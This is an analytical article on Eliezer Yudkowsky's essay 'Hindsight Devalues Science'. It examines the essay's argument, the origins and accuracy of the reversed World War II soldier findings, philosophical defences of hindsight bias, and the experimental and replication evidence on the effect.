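# "Hindsight Devalues Science": Yudkowsky on why findings seem obvious afterwards

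## What does the essay argue, and does the argument hold?

*Hindsight Devalues Science* is a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, who posted it on the blog Overcoming Bias on 17 August 2007. It discusses how hindsight bias affects the way people read research. People who know an outcome judge it to have been more predictable than people who don't know it do, so readers who learn what a study found tend to feel that they could have predicted it. Yudkowsky argues that, because of this feeling, researchers get too little credit and readers fail to notice findings that contradict their own beliefs. The essay is part of the Sequences, a large collection of posts Yudkowsky wrote between 2006 and 2009, which became core reading on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning.

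### Hindsight bias

Psychologists usually measure the bias by comparing foresight groups, which judge the possible outcomes without knowing the result, with hindsight groups, which learn the result and then estimate what they would have thought otherwise. In an experiment that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, students read about an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and gave probabilities for four endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one. One group heard nothing about the ending. Each of the other four heard that a different ending was the true one, and each rated the ending it had heard as more probable than the other groups did. Yudkowsky describes this experiment in a companion post, *Hindsight bias* (2007), but credits it to a different 1975 paper, which Fischhoff wrote with Ruth Beyth. The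 legal scholar Chris Sanchirico cites the correct paper in *Finding Error* (2003).

The term "hindsight bias" covers several effects. In their review *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) list distorted memory, beliefs about how likely the event objectively was, and beliefs about one's own ability to predict it. People can show one of these without the others. In the experiment behind *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants remembered their earlier expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, yet rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable after it happened than before. Much of the dispute over Yudkowsky's argument depends on which of these effects is at issue.

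### The argument, step by step

Yudkowsky begins with a complaint from Cullen Murphy, then an editor of *The Atlantic*, that day after day social scientists discover that people's behavior is "pretty much what you'd expect." Yudkowsky replies that the expectation "is all hindsight." He then cites the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr., who dismissed studies of American soldiers in the Second World War as "ponderous demonstrations" of common sense. Yudkowsky lists five findings from those studies, each with a ready explanation.

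| Finding, as the reader first meets it | Explanation attached to it |
|---|---|
| Better-educated soldiers had more trouble adjusting than less-educated ones | Street-smart men were readier for the stress of battle |
| Southerners coped better than Northerners with the heat of the South Sea Islands | Southerners had more experience of hot weather |
| White privates were keener than Black privates to become noncommissioned officers | Years of oppression wear down ambition |
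| Southern Black soldiers preferred Southern white officers to Northern ones | Southern officers had more practice in dealing with Black people |
| Soldiers were more eager to go home during the fighting than after it | During the fighting their lives were in danger |

Yudkowsky then asks readers how many of the five supposed findings they could have predicted, and whether any of them counts against their "model," his word for the set of beliefs from which a person's expectations follow. He then reveals that all five are the opposite of what the researchers found. The demonstration is the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld's, taken from a psychology textbook by David Myers, and Yudkowsky takes the reversal on trust at this point. A reader who accepted the false findings has failed his test of a good reasoner, who should be "more confused by fiction than by reality."

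The trick works well, but a reader's accepting all five statements doesn't by itself show hindsight bias, because nobody has compared that reader with anyone who had to guess. A reader who accepts a statement because an author presents it as a research finding is trusting a source, which is usually sensible. The list does show that explanations are easy to come up with. Each false finding came with a reason that sounded good, so the ease of finding a reason is poor evidence that anyone would have predicted the result.

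Yudkowsky seems aware of the missing comparison, because he next supplies a rough version of it: "Unless, of course, I reversed the results again." The reader now does not know which way the findings go, and Yudkowsky asks whether thinking about them in this state feels different from explaining a "known" answer a minute earlier. This is a one-person experiment with a foresight condition and a hindsight condition. The reader has already seen both versions of every finding, so the experiment is not clean, but it makes the difference between guessing and explaining easy to feel.

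For experimental evidence, Yudkowsky cites Daphna Baratz, who found that college students rated both true findings and their opposites as what they "would have predicted." Yudkowsky argues that people undervalue how surprising findings are, and thinks this is worst for the discoveries they understand, because they can fit these into what they already believe. Someone who knows neurology or physics and reads the news in that field probably underestimates how surprising it is. Baratz tested college students, however, and Yudkowsky cites no experiment showing the effect in knowledgeable readers. Yudkowsky says that undervaluing surprise is unfair to researchers and, worse, keeps readers from noticing when they are looking at evidence against their own views. The essay closes by advising readers to make "a conscious effort to be shocked enough."

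"All hindsight" is too strong an answer to Murphy. Hindsight bias makes people overestimate how predictable a finding was, but the finding may still have been fairly predictable. Measuring how much of Murphy's expectation is hindsight would require testing how well people predict such findings before reading them.

### The second harm in numbers

The reasoning behind the second harm is arithmetical, though the essay contains no arithmetic. Yudkowsky states the principle in *Hindsight bias*: a model is tested by how much probability it assigned to the outcome that occurred, and hindsight distorts the test because people think their model assigned more than it did.

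Here is an invented illustration. A reader has two models, A and B, and considers them equally likely to be right. A study then reports a result R, to which A gave a probability of 20% and B gave 80%. By Bayes' theorem, the reader's new confidence in A should be

P(A | R) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.20.

So A should fall from 50% to 20%. But suppose that the reader, knowing R, misremembers A as having given it 60%. The sum becomes

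(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.43.

A has lost seven points when it should have lost thirty, so this reader has learned very little about A despite reading the study and believing it. The error also builds up. After three independent results of the same kind, A should be at about 1.5%, but a reader who makes the same mistake each time will leave it at about 30%.

How much the result should change the reader's belief in A depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. If the reader inflated both in proportion, to 24% and 96%, the probability of A would still fall to 20% and the inflation would do no harm. But a probability of 80% has little room to rise, so a general feeling of "I would have expected that" mostly benefits the model that predicted badly.

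### Where the essay sits in the Sequences

Most of this argument draws on two earlier posts. In *Your Strength as a Rationalist* (2007), Yudkowsky describes a stranger in a chatroom who said that paramedics had examined a friend with chest pains and left the friend at home. The story did not fit what Yudkowsky knew about ambulance crews, who have to take such patients to hospital, but he found a way to explain it anyway. The friend turned out to have made it up. The line about fiction and reality comes from this post, and the next sentence gives the reason: "If you are equally good at explaining any outcome, you have zero knowledge."

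The other is *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). It opens with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and who in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. A wicked life proved guilt, and so did a virtuous one, since witches pretend to be virtuous. Yudkowsky's point is that probability theory forbids this. Before looking, the average of the beliefs you might end up with must equal the belief you have now:

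P(A) = P(A | R) × P(R) + P(A | not R) × P(not R).

The reader in the illustration breaks this rule. R and its opposite were equally likely beforehand. An honest reader ends with A at 20% if R happens and at 80% if it does not, which averages to the original 50%. The reader with the faulty memory ends at 43% or 80%, an average of about 61%, so even before opening the journal, this reader can expect, on average, to become more confident in A. Spee's accusers made the same mistake more crudely. Yudkowsky says this is why scientists write down their predictions in advance.

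*Hindsight bias*, posted the day before the essay, gives everyone that advice and a reason why milder advice would not be enough. Yudkowsky reports an experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski about a city that had not posted a watcher at its drawbridge. Participants were told to find the city negligent if the foreseeable chance of a flood exceeded 10%. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 76% thought precautions unnecessary. Of those who also knew that a flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent. A third group knew of the flood and was explicitly told to avoid hindsight bias, and 56% of them still found the city negligent.

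That result casts doubt on the essay's closing advice to make a conscious effort to be shocked. If an instruction to resist the bias moved the figure by one point, there is little reason to think that this effort will do much better. The essay relies on the remedy in an earlier post, "Hindsight Bias," and the two originally appeared as a pair. LessWrong's index of the *Original Sequences* places the essay twelfth of 29 in "Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions," directly after "Hindsight Bias," and also fourth of five in a shorter sequence called "Noticing Confusion." In *Map and Territory*, the first part of the 2015 book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, the essay is number 29 and still closes "Noticing Confusion," but it follows "Conservation of Expected Evidence." "Hindsight Bias" is missing, so readers of that volume get the advice to be shocked without the finding that warnings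 did not help.

Yudkowsky was working on the subject before any of these posts, as a draft of the chapter *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* is dated 31 August 2006. The published version (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses hindsight bias to explain why societies prepare badly for catastrophes. Looking back at the space shuttle *Challenger*, people see a faulty O-ring that engineers should have fixed. Without hindsight, the engineers would have had to attend to every warning sign that looked equally serious, which would have cost far more than fixing the O-ring. People also draw lessons that are too specific. After September 11, for example, the US aviation authority banned box-cutters from aircraft, when the broader lesson was to prepare for events that nobody anticipates.

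### Is hindsight bias a mistake at all?

The most direct challenge to all this comes from the philosopher Brian Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019). Hedden defines hindsight bias as being more confident that some earlier body of evidence supported a hypothesis when you know that the hypothesis is true. One version, where H is the hypothesis, S is the degree to which the earlier evidence supported it and t is some threshold for strong support, is

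P(S > t | H) > P(S > t).

Hedden thinks this is often exactly what a rational person should believe, for two reasons.

The first is that an outcome is evidence about what the earlier evidence was. A juror in a train derailment case has read a summary, but a long-time railroad employee had seen things that no summary could convey. Evidence points toward the truth more often than away from it, so learning that the train derailed should make the juror somewhat more confident that the railroad's employees had signs of danger.

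The second reason applies even to someone who has all the earlier evidence, because people can be unsure what their evidence supports. Hedden imagines a person who is calculating a patient's risk of a rare cancer from raw data but can't remember which of two ways to write one step of the formula is right. One gives a probability of 0.999 and the other gives 0.001. If the person then learns that the patient did get the cancer, they should favor the first calculation, because the outcome is evidence about what the same data supported.

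Hedden calls the defense partial, because people may shift further than the outcome warrants, or shift because it is comforting. Still, the argument is good, and it exposes a weakness in Yudkowsky's legal example. Sanchirico, whom Yudkowsky cites (as "Sanchiro") for the importance of hindsight bias in court, had made a similar case in 2003. Participants in the drawbridge experiment could reasonably suppose that a city which had built the bridge and run it for months knew more about debris than they did. If so, the flood was some evidence of what the city knew, and part of the gap between the groups is not error.

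Sanchirico, however, makes a distinction that matters a great deal for the essay. It can be rational to use an outcome to judge what better-informed people knew, but it is irrational to use it to judge what you yourself would have thought without knowing it. Sanchirico calls that part of hindsight bias "unassailable," both in theory and in the data.

Kevin Dorst, another philosopher, disputes even this. In *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* (2024) Dorst extends Hedden's argument to a person's own past opinions. People are often unsure exactly how confident they were. If you also trust your judgment, in the sense that you think your confidence tends to be higher for things that are true, then learning that something is true should raise your estimate of how confident you were in it. Dorst proves that this holds precisely when your earlier probability and the truth have a positive covariance:

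E[P(R) | R] > E[P(R)] if and only if Cov[P(R), truth of R] > 0.

The theorem is correct, but it does not justify judging model A too leniently. A shift can be a reasonable estimate of what the reader used to think and still spoil the test of A. Suppose the reader in the illustration cannot recall whether A gave the result 20% or 60%, thinks the two equally likely, and would trust A's number in either case. The best estimate before the result is 40%. After the result, 60% becomes three times as likely as 20%, and the best estimate rises to 50%, which is Dorst's rational shift. But the right figure for testing A is still 40%, which brings A down to 33%. A reader who uses 50% leaves A at 38%, having counted the result twice, once to revise the memory of the prediction and again to grade the prediction.

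Dorst also grants that the argument does not show the size of people's actual shifts to be rational, and that it does not apply to people who know what their earlier probability was. People who write their predictions down do know, so Dorst gives Yudkowsky's readers no reason to stop keeping records.

In a published reply to Hedden, *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* (2024), Mikkel Gerken restates Hedden's insights as two principles. Gerken argues that psychologists often recognize these principles already and design their studies around them, so ample evidence of real bias remains. Sanchirico, writing two decades earlier, offers some support for this, reporting that experimental psychologists had acknowledged that people can use outcomes rationally and had tried to control for it, while a search of the large legal literature found only two mentions, both in footnotes.

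### Which question the essay needs

The discussion so far has mixed two questions, "what did I expect?" and "what should I have expected?" Hedden's main argument concerns the second. If a surprising result turns out to be true, it is reasonable to suspect that the evidence favored it more than you saw, and to reason differently next time. A commenter under *Hindsight bias* asked whether such updating isn't rational. Another replied that it is, and that the error is being convinced that the outcome should have been obvious to someone without the data. Hedden would not fully accept that reply, because the outcome is some evidence about whether it should have been obvious.

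The essay's second harm needs only the first question. Yudkowsky worries about evidence that doesn't fit "what you really would have expected," and a model is judged by the probability it gave, whatever a better reading of the evidence would have given. To conclude "I should have expected this," a person has to admit that they did not, which is the admission Yudkowsky wants. People can apparently tell the questions apart to some degree. In an experiment in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who already knew the outcome gave it an average probability of about 59% under hindsight instructions, and about 49% when the experimenters then asked them for a foresight judgment.

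The first harm, that researchers get too little credit, is harder to defend by argument alone because it depends on what other people expected. An objector in Murphy's position can borrow from Hedden, who extends the argument from what the evidence supported to what people believed, on the grounds that a true finding is some evidence that sensible people already leaned toward it. But this is weak evidence compared with the answers of people who have not yet seen the finding. The same goes for most readers of the soldier list. Before they read it, they had no opinion about Southerners in the South Sea Islands, so they have no past belief to recall and can only guess what they would have said.

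## Where did the soldier findings come from, and were they really reversed?

The findings come from *The American Soldier*, the usual name for the first two volumes of a four-volume work on the US Army's attitude surveys during the Second World War. The Army's Research Branch questioned about half a million soldiers on subjects ranging from their officers to their hopes of getting home. The branch's chief social science analyst, the sociologist Samuel Stouffer, then chaired an editorial subcommittee of the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), which worked from formerly classified reports on more than 200 studies. Princeton University Press published the two volumes in 1949. They caused a short controversy and then, in the words of the SSRC's *The American Soldier 40 Years Later*, "gradually faded into the background."

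### Two reviews of one book

Yudkowsky's list of five findings comes from Lazarsfeld's 1949 review of *The American Soldier*. Yudkowsky joins it to Schlesinger's separate review from the same year. He quotes Schlesinger's phrase about "ponderous demonstrations," writes "For example," and then gives the list, so readers would assume that Schlesinger had called the five findings common sense.

Schlesinger's review, *The Statistical Soldier* (1949), ran in the August issue of *Partisan Review*. It describes most of the work as "a ponderous demonstration in Newspeak" of familiar facts, Newspeak being the official language in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which had come out that June. Schlesinger gave four examples:

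- New recruits dislike noncommissioned officers.
- Front-line troops resent troops in the rear.
- Combat soldiers are more anxious than other soldiers.
- Married privates are likelier than single ones to worry about their families back home.

None of these is on Yudkowsky's list. Schlesinger presented them as real findings, so the list does not show that he mistook false findings for common sense. To show that he was wrong to call the four obvious, someone would have to ask people who had never seen the surveys about them. Most people would probably get the one about married privates right, though that judgment, too, is made knowing the answer.

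Schlesinger had a second complaint, which hindsight bias does not explain. Besides questioning whether this kind of research produced anything new, Schlesinger questioned whether it produced more certain knowledge, and thought its practitioners were still "in the stage of alchemy, not of chemistry." Schlesinger preferred the cartoonist Bill Mauldin's small book *Up Front*, supplemented by the work of the war correspondent Ernie Pyle. A soldier quoted in Stars and Stripes (2021), the US military's newspaper, likewise advised the Army to "listen to Ernie Pyle." Still, Schlesinger granted that the surveys had been very useful to the Army, and admired the researchers for opposing policies they thought unwise.

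A better reply to Schlesinger than the list is that a survey can be worth doing even when everyone can guess the general result. The War Department's *What the Soldier Thinks* (1944), a restricted digest of the surveys for commanders, reported that enlisted men overseas wrote in more comments about officers' privileges than about anything else except going home. Few privates would have been surprised by that. It also describes an area where 61% of the men said that few or none of their officers took a personal interest in them. Only a minority of these men said that none of their officers "knew his stuff." Someone could easily have predicted the resentment without knowing whether the men also doubted their officers' competence, which a commander needed to know to fix the problem.

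### How the list reached Yudkowsky

Lazarsfeld's review appeared in *Public Opinion Quarterly*. Grogan-Kaylor, in *Everything Is Obvious Once You Know The Answer*, quotes its first three statements. According to these statements, better-educated men showed more "psycho-neurotic symptoms" than less-educated men, men from rural backgrounds were usually in better spirits than men from cities, and Southerners stood the climate of the South Sea Islands better than Northerners. Lazarsfeld calls relationships like these the "bricks" of an empirical social science, then asks why anyone should spend so much money and energy establishing such obvious things. He suggests it might be wiser to take them for granted and go on to something more sophisticated. He then reveals that every one of the statements "is the direct opposite of what actually was found."

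So the list began as a defense of survey research, 26 years before Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight. Textbooks later used it to teach hindsight bias. Students taking a McGraw Hill quiz must choose what Lazarsfeld meant the false results to demonstrate, and the only sensible option is "how the I-knew-it-all-along phenomenon works," a later name for that bias. Lazarsfeld was certainly attacking the feeling of obviousness, but he did not measure it, and the psychological theory attributed to his review in the quiz came later.

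Yudkowsky used Myers's textbook *Exploring Social Psychology*. The acknowledgment at the top of the Read the Sequences copy describes the essay as "closely based" on an excerpt from that book. By this stage, the statement about rural and city men was gone, and "psycho-neurotic symptoms" had become trouble adjusting, a much broader description.

Other versions differ in other ways. A reader's comment under the essay quotes a different psychology textbook, which presents the claim that Black soldiers were less motivated than white soldiers to become officers and gives the opposite as the true result. Yudkowsky's version concerns noncommissioned officers, such as sergeants. Wanting to become a sergeant is a different ambition from wanting to become an officer, particularly in a segregated army, so a survey could find different results for each.

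### Checking the five findings

Lazarsfeld's corrections cover two of Yudkowsky's five findings, those about education and climate. The Army's wartime digest supports a third, about going home. We could not check the two findings about race against Lazarsfeld's corrections or the survey volumes, and we have not checked any of the five against the volumes' tables.

Lazarsfeld reports that poorly educated soldiers were more neurotic than highly educated ones. This reverses the statement about symptoms, but it less clearly reverses Yudkowsky's statement about adjustment. In 1949 The Harvard Crimson's *Stouffer, Research Scientists, Study G.I. Fears, Emotions* reported that the researchers had concluded that adjustment and training suffered because most selectees were better educated than their superiors. This doesn't contradict Lazarsfeld, since it compares selectees with their superiors and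 not with less-educated selectees. But it suggests that education could cause trouble in the Army that a count of neurotic symptoms would miss.

The climate finding was not reversed. Lazarsfeld's correction is that Southerners showed "no greater ability than Northerners to adjust to a tropical climate," but the opposite of "Southerners coped better" is "Southerners coped worse." The mistake predates Yudkowsky's essay, since Lazarsfeld himself calls every statement the direct opposite of the truth. Yudkowsky repeated that claim without the correction. One commenter looked up Myers's text, found that it too said only that Southerners were not more likely to adjust, and objected that "opposite" was unfair. A reader who had expected a small Southern advantage was a little wrong, which is much weaker evidence against their model than getting the direction backwards would be.

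Later uses of the findings are rather good evidence for Yudkowsky's wider point. In a course exercise called *GROUP TASK #3*, students propose a theory to explain each of what it labels the actual findings, including that Southerners coped worse with the heat than Northerners. When a commenter on the essay couldn't see why Southerners had done no better, someone suggested that they were used to hot weather and so made no real effort against it, whereas Northerners had to. That explanation sounds plausible, but it could also explain Southerners doing worse, which Lazarsfeld never reported.

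The evidence for the finding about going home comes from before the end of the war. In November 1944 the War Department looked at soldiers in areas the fighting had already passed by, to prepare commanders for Germany's surrender. The digest describes the wish to get home as strong among troops everywhere, and adds that when military necessity relaxes, this desire "is unleashed in its full force." It forecast many new complaints after victory in Europe about any delay in returning. This fits the reversal, in which men wanted to go home more once the fighting was over. But it is a forecast drawn from quiet areas, and it does not compare the same men before and after the surrender.

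Lazarsfeld's correction on promotion is a true reversal, since Black soldiers were more eager for promotion than white soldiers. The evidence on officers is weaker. *GROUP TASK #3* states that Southern Black soldiers preferred Northern white officers, but it gives no survey figures and gets the climate finding wrong. The textbook passage in the comments doesn't mention this preference.

Stars and Stripes quotes a Black soldier who found it "impossible to understand" how the Southern white man's brain worked. It also reports that 85% of soldiers from the South and 75% of those from the North thought Black and white soldiers should train and serve separately. This evidence makes a preference for Northern officers easy to believe but does not establish it, because the quotation gives only one man's view and the percentages measure soldiers' views on segregation. Yudkowsky warns about this kind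 of reversal, which is easy to believe after reading it.

### What the demonstration can show

Even if all five reversals were exact, the list would still lack a foresight group, and readers who believed it would mostly be showing that they trusted the writer. One commenter pointed out that readers had no real reason to suspect that the statements were meant to fool them, and wondered whether someone had chosen the statements because they contradict what people expect. If so, the commenter argued, a model that got them wrong might still be a good one.

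This objection about selection seems right to me to be the most damaging, and a little arithmetic makes it clearer.

Suppose that common sense correctly predicts 90 out of 100 findings. A writer who picks five of the ten surprises can make common sense look useless, and Lazarsfeld had two long volumes to choose from. Another commenter added that the five statements concern one army in one war, and that social science might still produce few important results that people could not have predicted. The commenter's example was that going without sleep is bad for people, which is important but already known to everyone. Five exceptions are enough to refute the claim that findings which sound obvious can safely go untested, but not the weaker claim that social science produces few important surprises.

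One commenter suspected that the explanations in brackets make the findings more believable through the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed story more probable than a bare claim, even though every added detail is one more thing that could be false. Yudkowsky presents each finding with a reason, so a reader who agrees may be responding to the reason. Some readers believed nearly all the findings, but several doubted that Southern Black soldiers preferred Southern white officers, and one said that none of the five findings had ever seemed predictable.

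The most useful comment came from a reader who suspected a trick and judged each statement as if somebody might have swapped it for its opposite at random. All five then sounded wrong. One reader's judgment is weak evidence, but the method is good, and coin flips would make it a proper test. For each finding, the writer would print the true version on heads and the reversed version on tails, tell readers about the procedure, and ask how probable each printed statement is.

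In Yudkowsky's version, a reader who trusts everything gets all five findings wrong and one who distrusts everything gets all five right, regardless of what they know about soldiers. If a separate coin flip decided whether to reverse each finding, both readers would get half right on average. Yudkowsky later suggests that the results might be reversed again, but that is equivalent to flipping one coin for the whole list, so a reader who knows one answer can work out the other four.

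Five items would still be too few to judge one person, since someone guessing at random gets at least four right about 19% of the time (6 of the 32 equally likely answer patterns). The climate item would also have to be removed, because both versions of it are false if there was no difference between Southerners and Northerners.

In the textbook *Social Psychology*, Myers (1983) describes a simpler demonstration without the trickery. Half of a group gets the supposed finding that people are most attracted to those whose traits differ from their own, and the other half gets the finding that people are most attracted to those with similar traits. Each half has a matching proverb, "Opposites attract" or "Birds of a feather flock together." Everyone explains the result and then says whether it is surprising. Myers writes that with fifty people in each half, virtually all find their version "not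 surprising."

This is an improvement on the soldier list, because nobody has to fall for a trick and the two halves can be compared. But Myers calls it a crude demonstration, and he describes his experience rather than giving numbers. Both halves are hindsight groups, and both have to explain the result before they rate it, which may make it seem less surprising. "Not surprising" is also a weak answer, because people can be unsurprised by something they couldn't have predicted, such as a coin landing heads. People who had no idea whether opposites attract could honestly give that answer to both versions.

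The result would mean more if Myers had asked people whether they would have predicted the finding. Suppose 80% of each half said yes. If the halves were alike to begin with, and no one could have predicted both results, the two figures should total at most 100%. They would total 160%, which means many of those people would be wrong about what they would have predicted.

Myers suspects that most conventional wisdom does apply under certain conditions, and does not conclude that common sense is usually wrong. Myers attributes the problem to common sense describing events after the fact more easily than it predicts them. On that view, Schlesinger could be right that anyone would have guessed which privates worried about their families, and Lazarsfeld could also be right that a feeling of obviousness is no substitute for a survey.

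## Do experiments show that known results seem obvious?

Experiments generally show that known results seem obvious, but the effect is moderate, and the evidence is weaker for research results than for historical events. Unlike the soldier list, Fischhoff's 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, which started the field, included a group of people who had to guess the outcome.

### Wars, riots and Aladdin

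The Gurkha war was one of four cases in Fischhoff's first experiment. The others were a near-riot in Atlanta and two patients in therapy. Most of the hindsight groups read a false ending, but the bias appeared in all 24 comparisons, with an average gap of 10.8 percentage points between the hindsight and foresight groups. English-speaking students who didn't know the ending put the chance of a British victory at 34%, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57%. The estimate for a Gurkha victory, which never happened, rose from 21% to 38% among students who had read that the Gurkhas won.

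These students only had to say how likely each ending was given the passage, so Hedden could reply that they had reasonably learned something from the ending. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. The gap barely shrank, to 9.2 points, and Sanchirico thinks nobody can defend this kind of error. In a third experiment, students guessed the answers of other students who did not know the ending, and the gap was 8.7 points. This result is relevant to Yudkowsky's complaint that researchers get too little credit.

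The effect was uneven, though. In the second experiment, students who had read of a British victory said they would have given it a 29.8% chance, while students who didn't know the outcome gave it 29.4%.

Fischhoff also asked how much each fact in the passage mattered. One fact was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses." Hebrew-speaking students who believed the British had won rated it 5.8 on a seven-point scale, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. Fischhoff proposed that people fit an outcome into what they already know as soon as they hear it, without noticing. This would also explain why it was so easy to think of a reason for each finding about soldiers.

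Fischhoff (1976), in *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information*, repeated the exercise with quiz questions. One asked whether Aladdin was Persian or Chinese. The answer is Chinese, to which people who had to guess gave an average probability of 13%. People who could see the answer thought they would have given it 32%. On average, then, they still expected to get the question wrong, but less badly than they really would have. Across 25 questions, the results for correct answers fell close to a line:

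claimed probability = 0.73 × actual probability + 0.24.

On this line, an answer that should get 20% gets 39%, while one that should get 80% gets 82%. The distortion is larger for low probabilities, as in the invented example of models A and B. With these numbers, confidence in A would fall from 50% to 32% when it should fall to 20%. The comparison is rough because ordinary imprecision also pulls low guesses toward the middle of the scale, and because quiz answers are not theories that people care about.

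Fischhoff had already made the essay's main point in 1975. He wrote that people who underestimate how much the past surprised them subject their hypotheses to "inordinately weak tests" and find little reason to change them. Yudkowsky's companion post, *Hindsight bias*, quotes the passage from a 1982 text. Fischhoff's inference is sensible, but none of these experiments measured whether people who showed the bias then revised their beliefs too little.

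Some evidence suggests that hindsight bias and learning can go together. Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating*, follow up an experiment by Groß and colleagues on the populations of countries. Participants who learned some of the true figures misremembered their earlier estimates as more accurate than they had been, but they also made better estimates for new countries. So a reader who overestimates how much they already knew may still have learned something. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because correcting a population figure is much easier than giving up a view of human nature.

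### From events to research results

Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) addressed Murphy's complaint in *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises*. Lay observers were calling results too predictable to need studies, and psychologists were under pressure to justify their funding. In three experiments, participants read how researchers had carried out a study. The hindsight group learned the result, then rated how surprising it was and how likely it was to replicate. The foresight group answered the same questions about results that might have occurred. The hindsight group was less surprised and more confident that the result would replicate. When the experimenters made hindsight participants explain how the study could have come out the other way, the difference shrank but did not disappear.

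In the first experiment, the foresight group considered two opposite results and the hindsight group considered only one. Some of the difference between the groups could therefore come from considering an alternative rather than from knowing the result. Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023) address this in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* by comparing groups across the original experiments. They note that the bias was smaller when both groups had considered two results than when both had considered one.

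Yudkowsky doesn't cite this paper in the essay. He relies on Baratz's 1983 study. Ruth Lassalle describes its general method in *Research is (not) trivial*, a post on a consultancy's blog. One group sees real findings, such as that churchgoers have more children than other people, and another group sees the exact opposites. Both groups then rate how trivial or unsurprising the findings are. Yudkowsky doesn't give the percentages of Baratz's students who said they would have predicted the version they saw. Those percentages matter because, as with Myers's proverbs, some of the students must be wrong only if the two groups' figures total more than 100%.

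In a much larger experiment, reported in *Research on Teaching*, Wong (1995) had 1,215 volunteers in Singapore and the San Francisco Bay Area rate the obviousness of 12 findings about teaching. As Munnich and colleagues describe it, participants read either the actual result of each study or its opposite, and some also got an explanation. The explanations raised the obviousness ratings. This supports the commenter who suspected that the reasons attached to the soldier findings helped make them seem obvious.

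In their review, Roese and Vohs report that outcomes with a straightforward causal explanation produce more hindsight bias than ambiguous ones, and that surprising outcomes increase the bias only if people can make sense of them. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's suggestion that people are worst at noticing surprise in the fields they understand, because a neurologist can explain more findings about the brain than a lawyer can. But a neurologist may also have firmer expectations to remember, and Wong's results don't show which matters more.

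### The replication record

Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, closely repeated both classic designs and found the bias in both. The repeat of Fischhoff's second experiment, with 890 participants, found an average effect of d = 0.60, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers. The repeat of the first experiment on research results, with 608 participants, found d = 0.40. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.40 puts the average person in the hindsight group above about 66% of the foresight group, compared with 50% if there were no effect, so the groups still overlap a great deal. Chen and colleagues also kept a complication from the original design, so the 0.40 may include some benefit from considering two results.

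FORRT, a project that tracks replications, lists three attempts to replicate Fischhoff's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*: the success by Chen and colleagues and failures by Pinto (2024) and by Seda and colleagues (2025). The two failures probably shouldn't count separately, because they look like two reports of one project. Both added a test of depressive symptoms and report the null result in almost the same sentence.

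In the later report, *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, Seda and colleagues found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians. Pooling all the comparisons gave a small effect of d = 0.12. The interval they print, 0.07 to 0.37, is not centered on that figure, so one of the numbers may be a misprint. Fischhoff's design needs five groups, so each had about 86 people if they were divided evenly. Groups of that size should reveal an effect of 0.60 more than nine times in ten, but an effect of 0.12 would usually go undetected. The result is therefore good evidence that the bias isn't always as large as Chen and colleagues found, but it does little to show that the bias doesn't exist.

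The failure by Munnich and colleagues bears most directly on the essay. They used four published studies, on subjects such as television and language delay or changing answers on a test. Some participants learned only what each study was about, some also learned its result, and some learned both the result and an explanation of it. Among 112 online workers, those told only the topic were the most surprised by all four results, but the difference was clearly significant for only one, and the groups did not differ in how much they expected the results to replicate. Among 166 psychology students, there was no reliable difference in surprise. Students given both the result and the explanation were, if anything, slightly more surprised than those given neither.

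Munnich and colleagues had fairly small groups, with about 37 workers or 55 students in each. In a simple comparison of two groups that size, an effect of 0.40 would reach significance only 40% to 55% of the time. But small samples can't explain why the students' ratings leaned the wrong way. The procedure is a likelier reason. Before giving any ratings, everyone, including the foresight group, had to explain how the actual result could have come about and then how the opposite could have, so they all had reasons for both answers. Munnich and colleagues suspect that this removed the bias, and planned to check by asking people about only one result.

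If they are right, their experiment and Chen's don't conflict much. People who see a result on its own, as newspaper readers do, find it somewhat less surprising than they should, but this mostly doesn't happen to people who have just had to argue for the opposite result.

### What reduces the bias

Fischhoff tried the obvious remedies early. In the last experiment of the 1976 report, 109 people saw quiz questions with the answers circled and said what they would have answered without help. Earlier participants, who had to guess, had assigned the correct answers an average probability of 53%.

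| Instructions to people who could see the answer | Probability they thought they would have given it |
|---|---|
| Answer as if you had not seen it | 62% |
| The same, and give the task as much attention as you can | 62% |
| The same, with an account of the bias and advice on avoiding it | 63% |

The advice in the last row included a worked example of the bias and told people to give some thought to how the wrong answer might also have fitted what they knew. Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), still concludes that warning people has "no discernible effect" and says only that helping them reconstruct past perspectives "might help."

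So telling people to consider the other side apparently isn't enough. Slovic and Fischhoff had more success when they made people do it, although they used descriptions of experiments rather than quiz questions, which may explain some of the difference. How much people are asked to do also matters. Munnich and colleagues describe a study by Sanna and colleagues that used the Gurkha war again. Participants who had to give two thoughts about an alternative ending came to see it as more likely, while those who had to give ten came to see it as less likely, presumably because they found it hard to think of ten and took the difficulty as a sign that the ending was far-fetched.

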